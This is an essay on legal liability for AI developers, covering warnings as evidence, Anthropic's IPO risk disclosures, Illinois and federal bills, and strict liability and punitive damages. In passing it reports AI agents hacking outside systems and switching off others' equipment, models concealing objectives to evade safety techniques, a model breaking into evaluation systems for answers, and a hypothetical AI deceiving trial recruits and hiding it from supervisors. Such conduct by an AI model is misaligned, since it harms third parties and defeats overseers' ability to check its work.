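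The nonprofits are seeking a court order rather than money. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the order would stop the defendants from developing or deploying more capable systems, and would bar AI systems from autonomously carrying out or directing research into such systems. The companies did not immediately comment. Bot Mutiny reported that, as of 13 November, none had filed a response and no court had ruled on the allegations.

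### Why it is harder to sue before the harm

The headline of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* suggests that even before this case, lawyers were sceptical that anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe. The nonprofits have to persuade a judge to act on something that has not happened, whereas the cold-store owner can show a court her ruined stock, and the court only has to decide who pays for it.

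The nonprofits also have to show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The nonprofits say that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from each company's models. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that was suing the insurer Aetna, provided that the association had not spent the resources on the lawsuit itself. But the nonprofits will still need to connect their spending to what each defendant did.

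They then need to show a real threat of future harm. The executives' warnings are of limited use here, because a one-in-four chance that AI goes badly covers the whole industry and has no date. A judge can infer little from it about what will happen if Google trains one more model. The July incident is better evidence, because it has already happened and something like it could easily happen again.

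The order itself may be the hardest part. The judge would have to decide what counts as "more capable", supervise companies that train models continuously, and weigh the harm the order might prevent against the benefits the public would lose. Developers that are not defendants could carry on. A judge could reasonably leave such a large decision to legislators. Awarding damages to the cold-store owner would raise none of these problems. If the nonprofits lose for these reasons, the ruling will have very little bearing on whether she can use the same warnings.

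### General warnings and particular harms

The warnings have a more basic weakness as evidence, including in ordinary damages claims, because a developer can foresee that AI will cause harm without foreseeing the harm the claimant suffered.

OpenAI relied on this sort of gap in a case about the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. A woman sued the company in federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the shooting. In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argued that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no duty to warn anyone who might have stopped him.

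"Warn" here means alerting somebody, such as the police, to a dangerous person, rather than telling users about a product's risks. Courts do not usually make companies protect strangers from other people's crimes, and the exceptions tend to depend on specific knowledge. In the best-known exception, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient had told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman the therapist could readily identify. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

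Altman's public statements about AI risk don't show that OpenAI had any reason to worry about this particular man. A claimant would have better evidence in the man's conversations and in records of whether OpenAI's systems had flagged them and whether an employee had read them. OpenAI's argument is therefore serious even if all its public warnings were true, but it would be much weaker if the records showed that someone at the company had seen the danger.

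The cold-store owner is in a better position because the agent did the damage itself, so she does not have to show that the developer is liable despite another person's crime. Her case still depends heavily on the wording of the warning. A report that the model sometimes takes drastic steps to complete a task helps her far more than a warning about extinction, because it describes the kind of behaviour that harmed her. The document most damaging to the developer would be a test report showing that the model, when asked to save electricity in a simulated building, had turned off a neighbour's equipment.

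A general warning, such as a speech about extinction, adds much less to a developer's expected costs than an ignored test result does. In the earlier invented example, a silent developer expected to pay $400,000 a year if it left the fault alone, because victims won 80% of the time. Suppose a general warning about AI risk raises their chance of winning to 84%. The expected bill rises to $420,000, which is still less than the $450,000 cost of the fix, so the developer has no financial reason to make it. If claimants also obtain the test report and juries triple the awards, the bill rises to at least $1.2 million and the developer makes the fix.

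Incidents also make executives' statements less important as evidence. Before July 2026, a claimant who wanted to prove that agents might hack outsiders could have cited a developer's predictions. Now she can cite an actual case. Claimants commonly use earlier accidents of the same kind to prove foreseeability, and this evidence works equally well against a company whose leaders have always said there is nothing to fear.

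### What Anthropic told its investors

A much longer set of warnings appeared on 26 October 2026 in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its initial public offering. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reported that "risk factors" take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

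Anthropic warned investors about ordinary risks, such as losing key staff, but also told them that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity, and that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives.

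A company has good legal reasons to tell investors about such risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue the company if its registration statement misstated or left out an important fact. They do not have to prove that the company was careless. An investor who loses money after an AI accident will find it hard to argue that Anthropic hid the risk.

In 1995 Congress gave companies that already have public shareholders further protection for their predictions. This safe harbour shields forward-looking statements from many private lawsuits if the company accompanies them with meaningful cautionary language. It expressly excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so Anthropic cannot use it for this prospectus. Anthropic would have to rely on an older doctrine, "bespeaks caution", which lets judges dismiss a claim about an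 optimistic forecast that came with specific warnings. Specific warnings are therefore especially useful to a company selling shares for the first time, which may explain some of the 93 pages.

None of this binds the cold-store owner, who has bought no shares and agreed to nothing. A company cannot cancel its duty to one person by warning someone else of the danger, just as a driver cannot escape liability to a pedestrian by warning his passengers that his brakes are bad. Her lawyer may be able to quote the prospectus in court even if she had never heard of it.

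In its IPO filing, Anthropic lists the risk that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Chakravorti (2026) highlights this line in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, and complains that the company counts harms to outsiders only where they might become costs to Anthropic. That is a fair description of what a prospectus is for, and it is also why the filing cannot serve as a warning to the people at risk.

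The passages about extinction would probably help the owner least, and plain statements about the present would help her more. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes a passage conceding that the company's safeguards are incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Securities law now gives companies a strong reason to tell investors about failures that have already occurred. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for describing a security risk as a mere possibility when, according to the investors, it had already found a serious problem. An admission that safeguards have failed is also useful to an injured stranger, although she would still have to connect it to the agent that spoiled her stock.

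The prospectus is poor evidence of Anthropic's motives. Companies have to disclose important risks when they sell shares, so the warnings do not show that Anthropic is unusually honest or that it is trying to escape blame. Anthropic has more choice over how long the list of risks is, but a longer list also protects it better against claims by investors.

### The incentive to say less

If specific findings are what hurt a developer in court, its lawyers have a reason to want fewer of them in writing. VandeHei and Allen call candour "good for safety but terrible for litigation" and predict that companies' chief lawyers will push for less of it. They give no example of a lawyer who has done so.

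Lawyers would protect a developer less by softening speeches about superintelligence than by asking engineers to keep speculation out of their messages, delaying a test until after release, or running an investigation through the legal department. Attorney-client privilege can keep the lawyers' communications in such an investigation out of discovery, but not the underlying facts. Each of these steps could make the product more dangerous. An engineer cannot fix a fault that a colleague was afraid to write down, and Japan's nuclear industry showed that habitually overlooking uncomfortable knowledge can lead to disaster.

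A little evidence could fit the prediction. As the previous section described, Altman and Amodei spoke less openly about extinction for a while as their companies grew, and Lovely thought that lawyers were part of the reason. The tone of Anthropic's prospectus is another possible sign. Mowshowitz (2026), who takes extinction risk seriously, read it closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". The central passage begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", which leaves out who raised them and whether the company agrees.

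But fear of injury claims is only one explanation for that style. A company selling shares wants buyers, and all prospectuses are written this way. Anthropic also had political reasons for caution. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reported that the company told investors its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

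However, in September 2026, the month before the filing, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Securities lawyers usually want executives to say as little as possible before an offering. If Anthropic's lawyers were trying to make him sound less alarming, this warning suggests they were having little success.

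So public warnings have not stopped, at least at Anthropic. For safety, it matters more whether engineers have become more cautious about what they test and record. Drafts showing lawyers' deletions would be good evidence that they have, as would testimony from employees whom lawyers had told not to run a test. Outsiders are unlikely to see either without a lawsuit or a whistleblower, and even legal discovery cannot recover results from tests that were never run.

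## The view that developers who disclose risks should get legal protection

If lawsuits discourage developers from running tests and writing down the results, legislators could offer legal protection to developers that do both. Supporters of this exchange hope it would make developers more candid. They also argue that companies may hold back useful products if they cannot predict what courts will make them pay. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming gave that reason when she introduced a federal bill in June 2025. According to her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), developers face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and differing state rules discourage investment in AI for fields such as medicine and law.

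The argument about investment is not very convincing for the largest developers, which have raised enormous sums while the law stayed unsettled. It is more plausible for a small company with a diagnostic tool, because a single malpractice award could bankrupt the company. The argument about candour applies better to large developers. Publishing a test result can prevent an accident, whereas a lawsuit usually reveals the result years after the accident has happened.

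### What Illinois SB 3444 offered

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), usually known as SB 3444, in the Illinois General Assembly that February. The bill would have protected only companies that train "frontier" models, defined as those that took more than 10^26 computational operations to train or had a computing cost above $100 million. The likely beneficiaries were OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026).

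The protection covered only "critical harms". A model had to cause or materially enable the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to come either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The cold-store owner's spoiled stock is worth far less than $1 billion, so the bill would not have affected her claim. Someone seriously injured by a model could also have sued a careless developer if 98 other people were seriously injured with her, but not if 99 were.

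A developer would not have been liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for this protection, it had to publish a safety protocol and follow it before releasing the model. It also had to publish a transparency report at release, summarising its test results and what it had done about the risks it found.

The bill set no standard for how good the protocol had to be. A developer had to summarise its tests, danger thresholds and cybersecurity, among other things. It only had to disclose "whether and how" it would use outside assessors, so a developer that planned to use none could comply by saying so. Developers could redact trade secrets and proprietary information, and no outsider had to check the redactions. A developer could also skip both documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference from one it had already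 evaluated.

A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's rules for general-purpose models or by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models. The agreement had to give the agency access, but the models did not have to pass the tests.

### A careless developer under the bill

Suppose the agent had got into the systems of a company that controls refrigeration for hundreds of warehouses and spoiled $1.2 billion of stock. The developer had published its protocol and its report, and had followed the protocol until release. It had also promised in the protocol to monitor the model after release. But two months before the accident, a customer reported that the agent had switched off a neighbour's equipment, and the message sat unread in an overloaded queue.

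A reasonable developer would have read the message, so the warehouse owners would have a good claim under ordinary negligence law, but probably not under SB 3444. Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and nobody at the developer had noticed this one. Breaking the promise to monitor would not have removed the developer's protection either, because the bill, as worded, required developers to follow the protocol before release, not after, to qualify for protection.

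The owners could still have sued the deployer, because the bill protected only developers. But few deployers could pay $1.2 billion, and the bill created no compensation fund. Most of the loss would have stayed with the owners and their insurers.

The bill would have had an equally odd effect on incentives, removing the financial reason to prevent the worst accidents but keeping it for smaller ones. Suppose a testing programme costing $300,000 a year would find and remove a fault that has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a huge loss. If the loss would be $900 million and victims win 80% of the time, the developer expects to pay $720,000 a year without the programme, so running it saves money. If the loss would be $1.2 billion, the developer expects to pay nothing even without the programme, provided that it doesn't know enough for its conduct to count as reckless.

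It might not have made developers much more candid either. A developer that found a fault through testing, reported it and then decided that the fix was too expensive would have created strong evidence of recklessness, and so risked losing its protection. If it had never run the test, it would have kept its protection unless a court decided that it had deliberately avoided finding out. Developers would therefore still have had a reason not to look for faults that are expensive to fix, which is the problem that offering protection in exchange for disclosure is supposed to solve.

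### OpenAI's reasons and the critics' reply

OpenAI supported the bill, and Caitlin Niedermeyer of its Global Affairs team testified in favour. PPC Land quotes her warning against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". She said state laws could work if they helped create a single federal system. A company spokesperson said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses.

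These are reasons for states to have similar safety rules, but not for those rules to come with immunity, since states could copy one another's disclosure requirements without changing negligence law.

Anthropic opposed the bill. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). That is slightly overstated, because developers would still have been liable for reckless conduct and for harms below the bill's thresholds. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked on bills to widen developers' liability, objected more precisely that developers would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for "a very weak requirement".

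Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the defendant's state of mind typically does not matter for highly dangerous activities. She was describing strict liability, which courts have not applied to AI models. But the bill also compares badly with ordinary negligence law, because recklessness is much harder to prove than carelessness.

Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, cited a poll in which 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. As he described it, the question left out what the companies would have to disclose in return, so the poll did not measure opinion on the full exchange. Cunningham soon retreated, writing in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include "sweeping liability relief for AI developers".

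SB 3444 gives the blame-avoidance view some support. The bill would have given developers legal protection in the kinds of catastrophe that their leaders warn about, and OpenAI lobbied for it. But OpenAI argued for the bill on grounds of consistency rather than danger, and its support does not show that it issued its warnings to get such protection.

### The rival bill and the law that passed

Anthropic instead backed SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, also in the Illinois General Assembly. It too would have made large developers publish safety plans, but it would have required each plan to be good enough to prevent "unreasonable catastrophic risk" if followed. It would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed such a risk. An outside auditor would have checked each year whether the developer had followed its plan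 and made only reasonable redactions. Developers would have had to report critical safety incidents to the state attorney general within 15 days.

Munis reported that the bill would make developers liable when their models seriously harmed children. Only the attorney general could have sued under the bill, for penalties of up to $1 million per violation for the largest developers and $50,000 for chatbot providers. Injured children and their families would have received none of that money. They could still have sued for ordinary negligence, and Illinois courts generally accept a breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence.

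Neither bill became law in the spring session. The Illinois General Assembly's official history of the shield bill, *SB3444* (2026), shows that it missed several deadlines and went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May. SB 3261 faced the same deadline and had no recorded votes a week earlier, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026).

A third bill, SB 315, did pass, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July, as JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reported. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for it, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. From 2028 it will require large developers to publish transparency reports and undergo yearly outside audits. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that amendments to it "clarify that no civil liability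 is created", and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that it has no private right of action. Victims therefore cannot sue under the new law itself, but it leaves in place the existing claims that SB 3444 would have taken away.

Illinois, California and New York now all require disclosure from the largest developers without giving them immunity in return. These laws count against the exchange view, which assumes that legislators have to offer something in return for disclosure. Its supporters can reply that compulsory reports may contain little useful information. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its precautions only in general terms. But SB 3444 would have accepted a bare-bones protocol too. Under either approach,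 somebody has to set a minimum standard and check that companies meet it.

### Immunity when a professional is in charge

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act), which Lummis introduced in the U.S. Congress (2025), handled disclosure better. It would protect developers from claims over errors their products make while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using them to serve a client.

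To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card, a technical document describing the model's training data, performance and limits. It would also have to publish the model's specification, including its hidden standing instructions and the guidance for the people who rate its answers during training, and give professionals clear documentation of known failures. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would have 30 days to update these documents after discovering a serious new failure, and would lose its immunity if missing that deadline caused the harm. It would also lose immunity for recklessness or wilful misconduct.

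Suppose a radiologist uses an AI tool that misses a tumour. If the tool's documentation warned that it performs badly on that type of scan and the radiologist ignored the warning, the patient can sue the radiologist, whose malpractice insurer will probably pay. If the radiologist took every reasonable precaution, the patient has no malpractice claim, and the RISE Act makes the developer immune even if a careful company would have caught the fault. The patient then bears the loss, because the bill has no compensation fund. Such cases would not be rare, because the bill's definition of an "error" includes false outputs that a reasonable developer could have foreseen would cause harm.

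The immunity could also apply to claims by third parties. If the property company in the cold-store example had hired a licensed engineer to run the agent, the developer could argue that the RISE Act barred the cold-store owner's claim, although she was never the engineer's client. Her chance of compensation would then depend on a court deciding that switching off her refrigerators was not an "error", or on the engineer having been careless and having good insurance.

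The bill's findings fit the blame-avoidance view better than SB 3444 does. They cite industry leaders' talk of superintelligence, and they argue for balancing incentives for innovation with transparency because AI systems may affect "the future of human civilization". A legislator therefore used the scale of the technology to help justify protecting the companies that build it. But the bill attracted little support. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), lists no cosponsors and no action after the bill's introduction.

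### The nuclear bargain

Congress has limited companies' liability in several other fields, including anti-terrorism technology approved under the SAFETY Act. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear power, is a particularly useful comparison because it limits what companies owe and arranges compensation for victims.

The operator of a large reactor must buy private insurance, now $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more than that, all operators of large reactors must contribute to a second layer of coverage, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Their liability is capped at that total, and Congress has promised to consider further help if the money runs out. In a serious accident, operators give up their main legal defences, so victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless. PPC Land reports that after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in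 1979, the insurance pools paid about $71 million for claims and litigation costs.

For a victim of ordinary carelessness, this is far better than SB 3444. It could even be better than unlimited liability, since a bankrupt company can pay only what it has. The shared second layer also gives each operator a financial interest in its competitors' safety. But no operator has to plan for losses above the cap, which are the ones a catastrophe would cause.

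Nuclear operators need licences and have their plants inspected, so they do not get this arrangement merely by publishing reports. Weil told Politico, as PPC Land reports, that scientists understand fairly well which regulations prevent nuclear disasters, but that there is no such consensus for AI. He thought that if the government covered AI's extreme risks without comparable regulation, it would be "giving up on policy for mitigating those risks".

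Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law and AI, suggested the smaller step of requiring AI companies to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to estimate the risks. Insurers can inspect a company and charge it more if it is careless, which no published protocol can do. But they may not be able to cover the largest losses, as Anthropic's prospectus acknowledged, so a fund for those losses would probably need contributions from developers, the government or both.

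### Protecting the report but not the conduct

SB 3444 and the RISE Act would both have given developers legal protection for their conduct in return for publishing certain information. A law can instead protect only the report, as in aviation. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have sent confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the lessons. NASA runs the system so that people do not have to report their mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend their licences. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and an injured passenger can still sue.

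Under a separate rule for crash investigations, claimants cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's final accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The rule lets the Board discuss causes frankly without deciding who pays. Claimants can still use the factual reports by the Board's investigators and obtain the airline's own records, and the airline remains liable for its carelessness.

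A similar law for AI could stop the cold-store owner from showing a jury the incident report that the developer sent to a regulator. She would still be entitled to the agent's logs, the test data and the engineers' messages. In the earlier example with a $450,000 fix, a silent developer expected to pay $400,000 a year, and one that had put its knowledge in writing expected to pay $1.2 million. If the jury never saw the report and nothing else proved what the developer knew, the developer that wrote the report would also expect to pay $400,000, so staying silent would no longer save money.

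Even so, $400,000 is less than the fix costs, so the developer would have no financial reason to make it. The regulator would have to read the report and order the fix. Confidential reporting works in aviation partly because the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft.

The protection can make it harder for victims to prove their case, because the report will sometimes be their best evidence, especially if outsiders can learn little about the developer in other ways. A developer could also attach every damaging document to a protected report and then refuse to hand any of them over. Legislators can prevent this by protecting only the report and leaving the underlying records open to discovery.

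NASA's system is also mainly for individuals, who fear losing their licences. The closest counterpart in AI would be an engineer who reports a skipped test, rather than a company that wants to limit its liability. Whistleblower laws already give such engineers some protection.

In 2015, Congress passed a narrower law of this type for cybersecurity. It protects companies that share information about cyber threats from lawsuits over the sharing, but not from lawsuits over the carelessness that let the hackers in. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that a new draft federal bill on AI would extend these protections.

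### Whether Congress would save ordinary injury claims

That draft, the Great American AI Act, is the most detailed recent attempt at a federal framework. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it for comment on 4 June 2026. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and pay licensed outside auditors to check their work. In return, for three years the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

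A loosely worded law that exempts developers from state regulation can also shield them from lawsuits. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. An analysis on the website of the Senate Commerce Committee argued that the moratorium would have blocked lawsuits over deaths that AI systems cause, because the Supreme Court treats "regulating" as including common-law claims. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). There was precedent for the concern, since the Supreme Court had held that federal law barred some smokers' claims after Congress standardised cigarette warnings.

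The Great American AI Act addresses this problem by exempting common-law remedies and laws of general applicability. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) confirms that the exemption includes product liability claims. The cold-store owner could therefore still sue for negligence, even over a test that the developer skipped before release. She might be unable to cite a breach of Illinois's safety law, but she could cite a breach of the federal requirements instead.

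New state statutes would be less secure. Bullock notes that the draft defines "development" broadly, to include training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. He expects courts to consider what a state law does in practice, not just its label. A state law that made AI developers strictly liable would not be common law and would single out AI. Developers could argue that its real purpose was to change how they train models. The state could reply that the law applies only after deployment, which the draft leaves to the states. The usual exemption for "generally applicable" laws might not settle the dispute, because experts barely agree on what the phrase means, according to LawAI.

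The draft would give one group, auditors, immunity from claims over losses from models they had audited, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The developer would remain liable, so victims could still sue their main defendant, but a careless auditor would risk losing its licence rather than having to pay damages.

Some proposals to preempt state AI rules would not shield developers from lawsuits. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a model statute, combines a three-year pause on state rules with a declaration that companies must answer for "reasonably avoidable and preventable harm". The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a federal bill, would preempt state rules on catastrophic risk but expressly leave the common law in place, the National Law Review reports. These examples suggest that federal proposals more often offer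 developers uniform regulation than immunity for disclosing risks.

Senate negotiators considered a different approach in September 2026. Their bill would create a duty of care requiring developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). The government could block some models, and a developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The commerce secretary might also get the power to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026).

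The Senate version of the duty of care, as reported, looks like a duty to the government, unlike the one in negligence law, and it might not let a victim sue at all. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the bill would override state AI laws and that the negotiators had published no text. Without the text, nobody can tell whether ordinary injury claims would survive. The talks had stalled by 29 September, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, thought it unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

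In October some Democrats proposed widening liability instead. A House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. On the same day the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic risks. Republicans controlled the Senate, so neither plan was likely to pass soon without their support.

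## The view that developers should pay whether or not they were careless

Suppose the developer of the cold-store agent had run every sensible test and acted on every complaint. The owner would lose an ordinary negligence case and pay for the ruined stock herself. Supporters of strict liability think this is unfair and bad policy. The developer chose to release a model that nobody could make fully safe and earns money from that choice, while the owner had no say in it.

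The economic argument for this policy is that a company that does not pay for the harm it causes will take too many risks. Governments can tax pollution because scientists can estimate the damage done by a ton of carbon dioxide, even though they cannot trace a particular flood to a particular power station. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) prefers lawsuits for AI because people usually cannot put a price on a new model's risks in advance, but can often trace an accident to the model that caused it.

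Under strict liability, a developer gains little by arguing that it gave warnings or that nobody could have prevented the accident, because the rule is meant for risks that remain after every reasonable precaution.

### The test for abnormally dangerous activities

Lawyers usually trace the rule to *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case from the 1860s. Water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had hired competent people to build the reservoir and had not been careless himself, but the judges made him pay.

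American judges now mostly use one of two tests, both from the American Law Institute. The older one, from 1977, lists six factors to weigh: how likely harm is, how severe it would be, whether reasonable care could remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits the place where it happens, and whether its value to the community outweighs the danger. Under the newer test, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

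Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that developers' own descriptions of their models fit this doctrine. ("Ultrahazardous" is an older word for abnormally dangerous.) Developers say their models are rapidly getting better at hacking and that safeguards will always be imperfect. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, points out that courts describe dynamite in much the same way. Blasting is useful and sometimes necessary, but debris may land where nobody expected it, however careful the crew is. On this argument, a developer that warns that no precaution can make its model safe helps the claimant satisfy the test.

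Porcaro's main example, OpenAI's hacking incident of July 2026, doesn't fit his argument very well. He himself says that OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards and took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible, which sounds like ordinary carelessness. His better example is a test at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that specialises in such work. A model there tried to break into the institute's own evaluation systems to find the answers to an impossible task.

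Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to activities that threaten injury or property damage, rather than financial loss or stolen data. This limit would not bar the cold-store owner's claim, because her spoiled stock is property damage, but it could bar a claim by a company that had lost only data.

"Common usage" is a more serious obstacle. The American Law Institute's commentary treats power lines as being in common usage even where a single company runs them, because they reach most people's homes. Very few companies can train a frontier model, which suggests the activity is uncommon, but a judge could easily treat chatbots like power lines. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release, as the legal scholar Kolt notes. Ramakrishnan adds that dangerous capabilities will soon spread to more developers, including foreign ones, which will make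 those capabilities harder to call uncommon.

Courts have also generally refused to apply the rule to companies that sell dangerous things rather than use them. A gun maker, for example, is not strictly liable under this doctrine for a shooting. A developer that runs its model on its own servers is arguably carrying on the dangerous activity itself, but one that lets customers download the model looks much more like a seller.

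The other factors give less support to strict liability. A model can act anywhere, so it makes little sense to ask whether it suits its location, and judges would disagree about whether its value outweighs its dangers. Courts applying existing law will therefore probably be reluctant to treat AI development as abnormally dangerous. A state legislature could declare that it is, and Porcaro suggests that states do so.

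### Making developers pay for near misses

Strict liability alone does not deal with harm too large for anyone to pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes of that size. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) summarises the two measures he would therefore add to strict liability. Developers would have to carry more insurance as their models became more dangerous, and courts would award punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure.

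His example of such an award is a clinical trial. An AI system has to recruit patients to test a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 of them, at a cost of $100,000 each, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also decides that deploying a system this deceptive carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

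0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Weil would make the developer pay another $2 billion in punitive damages, which would give each patient another $20 million. Courts cannot collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or destroys the legal system, so he wants them to make the developer pay for that risk when a smaller accident reveals it.

The $2 billion award gives developers the right incentive only if every deployment this dangerous ends in such a lawsuit. If only one in ten does, the award must be $20 billion. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, accepts that near misses must be much more common than catastrophes for his plan to work. With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If that loss is $10 billion, the limit is $10 trillion. With only ten near misses for every catastrophe, the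 limit drops to $100 billion.

A developer might also eliminate near misses without making a catastrophe much less likely, for instance by training its models out of the small frauds that people notice. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his proposal, Weil acknowledges this danger. He wants the size of the award to depend heavily on whether preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. A jury would need good evidence about that, and he admits that estimating these risks is a formidable challenge. He replies that regulators have to make similar guesses, and have to do so before anything has gone wrong.

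There are legal barriers too. Weil thinks state courts could drop the usual requirement of malice or recklessness for punitive damages, but they cannot override the federal constitution. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and the award in Weil's example is 200 times the ordinary damages. The Court has sometimes compared an award with the harm that could have happened, which supports his argument, but never with a hypothetical catastrophe on this scale.

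These awards would also make a developer's statements matter again. A jury looking for a figure such as 0.2% would naturally turn to the developer's own risk assessments. A developer that had written down a high estimate could owe billions more than one that had never made an estimate, which would give developers a new reason to avoid quantifying risks.

### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan has written a long reply to supporters of strict liability. He defends negligence as the main basis for suing AI developers, provided that judges improve it and legislators add regulation that applies before anyone gets hurt.

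He and Weil disagree most directly about what negligence covers. Weil says courts ask how carefully someone did a thing, and rarely whether they should have done it at all. If he runs someone over in his SUV, the court asks whether he was speeding or drunk, not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. He expects courts to treat the release of a poorly understood model the same way, which would protect a developer that runs all the standard tests from liability.

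Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a product can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anybody to use. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer that defended a dangerous release by saying it could not reduce the risk would invite punitive damages. He also looked for cases in which a developer had answered a claim about a model's dangerous behaviour by calling the behaviour impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers facing such claims all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

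This is a good answer to Weil's broadest claim, but it doesn't cover every case. A drug that nobody should take is an extreme example. Most models are useful, and a jury could reasonably decide that releasing one was justified despite a small remaining risk. If that risk then materializes and ruins the owner's stock, she recovers its full value under strict liability but nothing under negligence.

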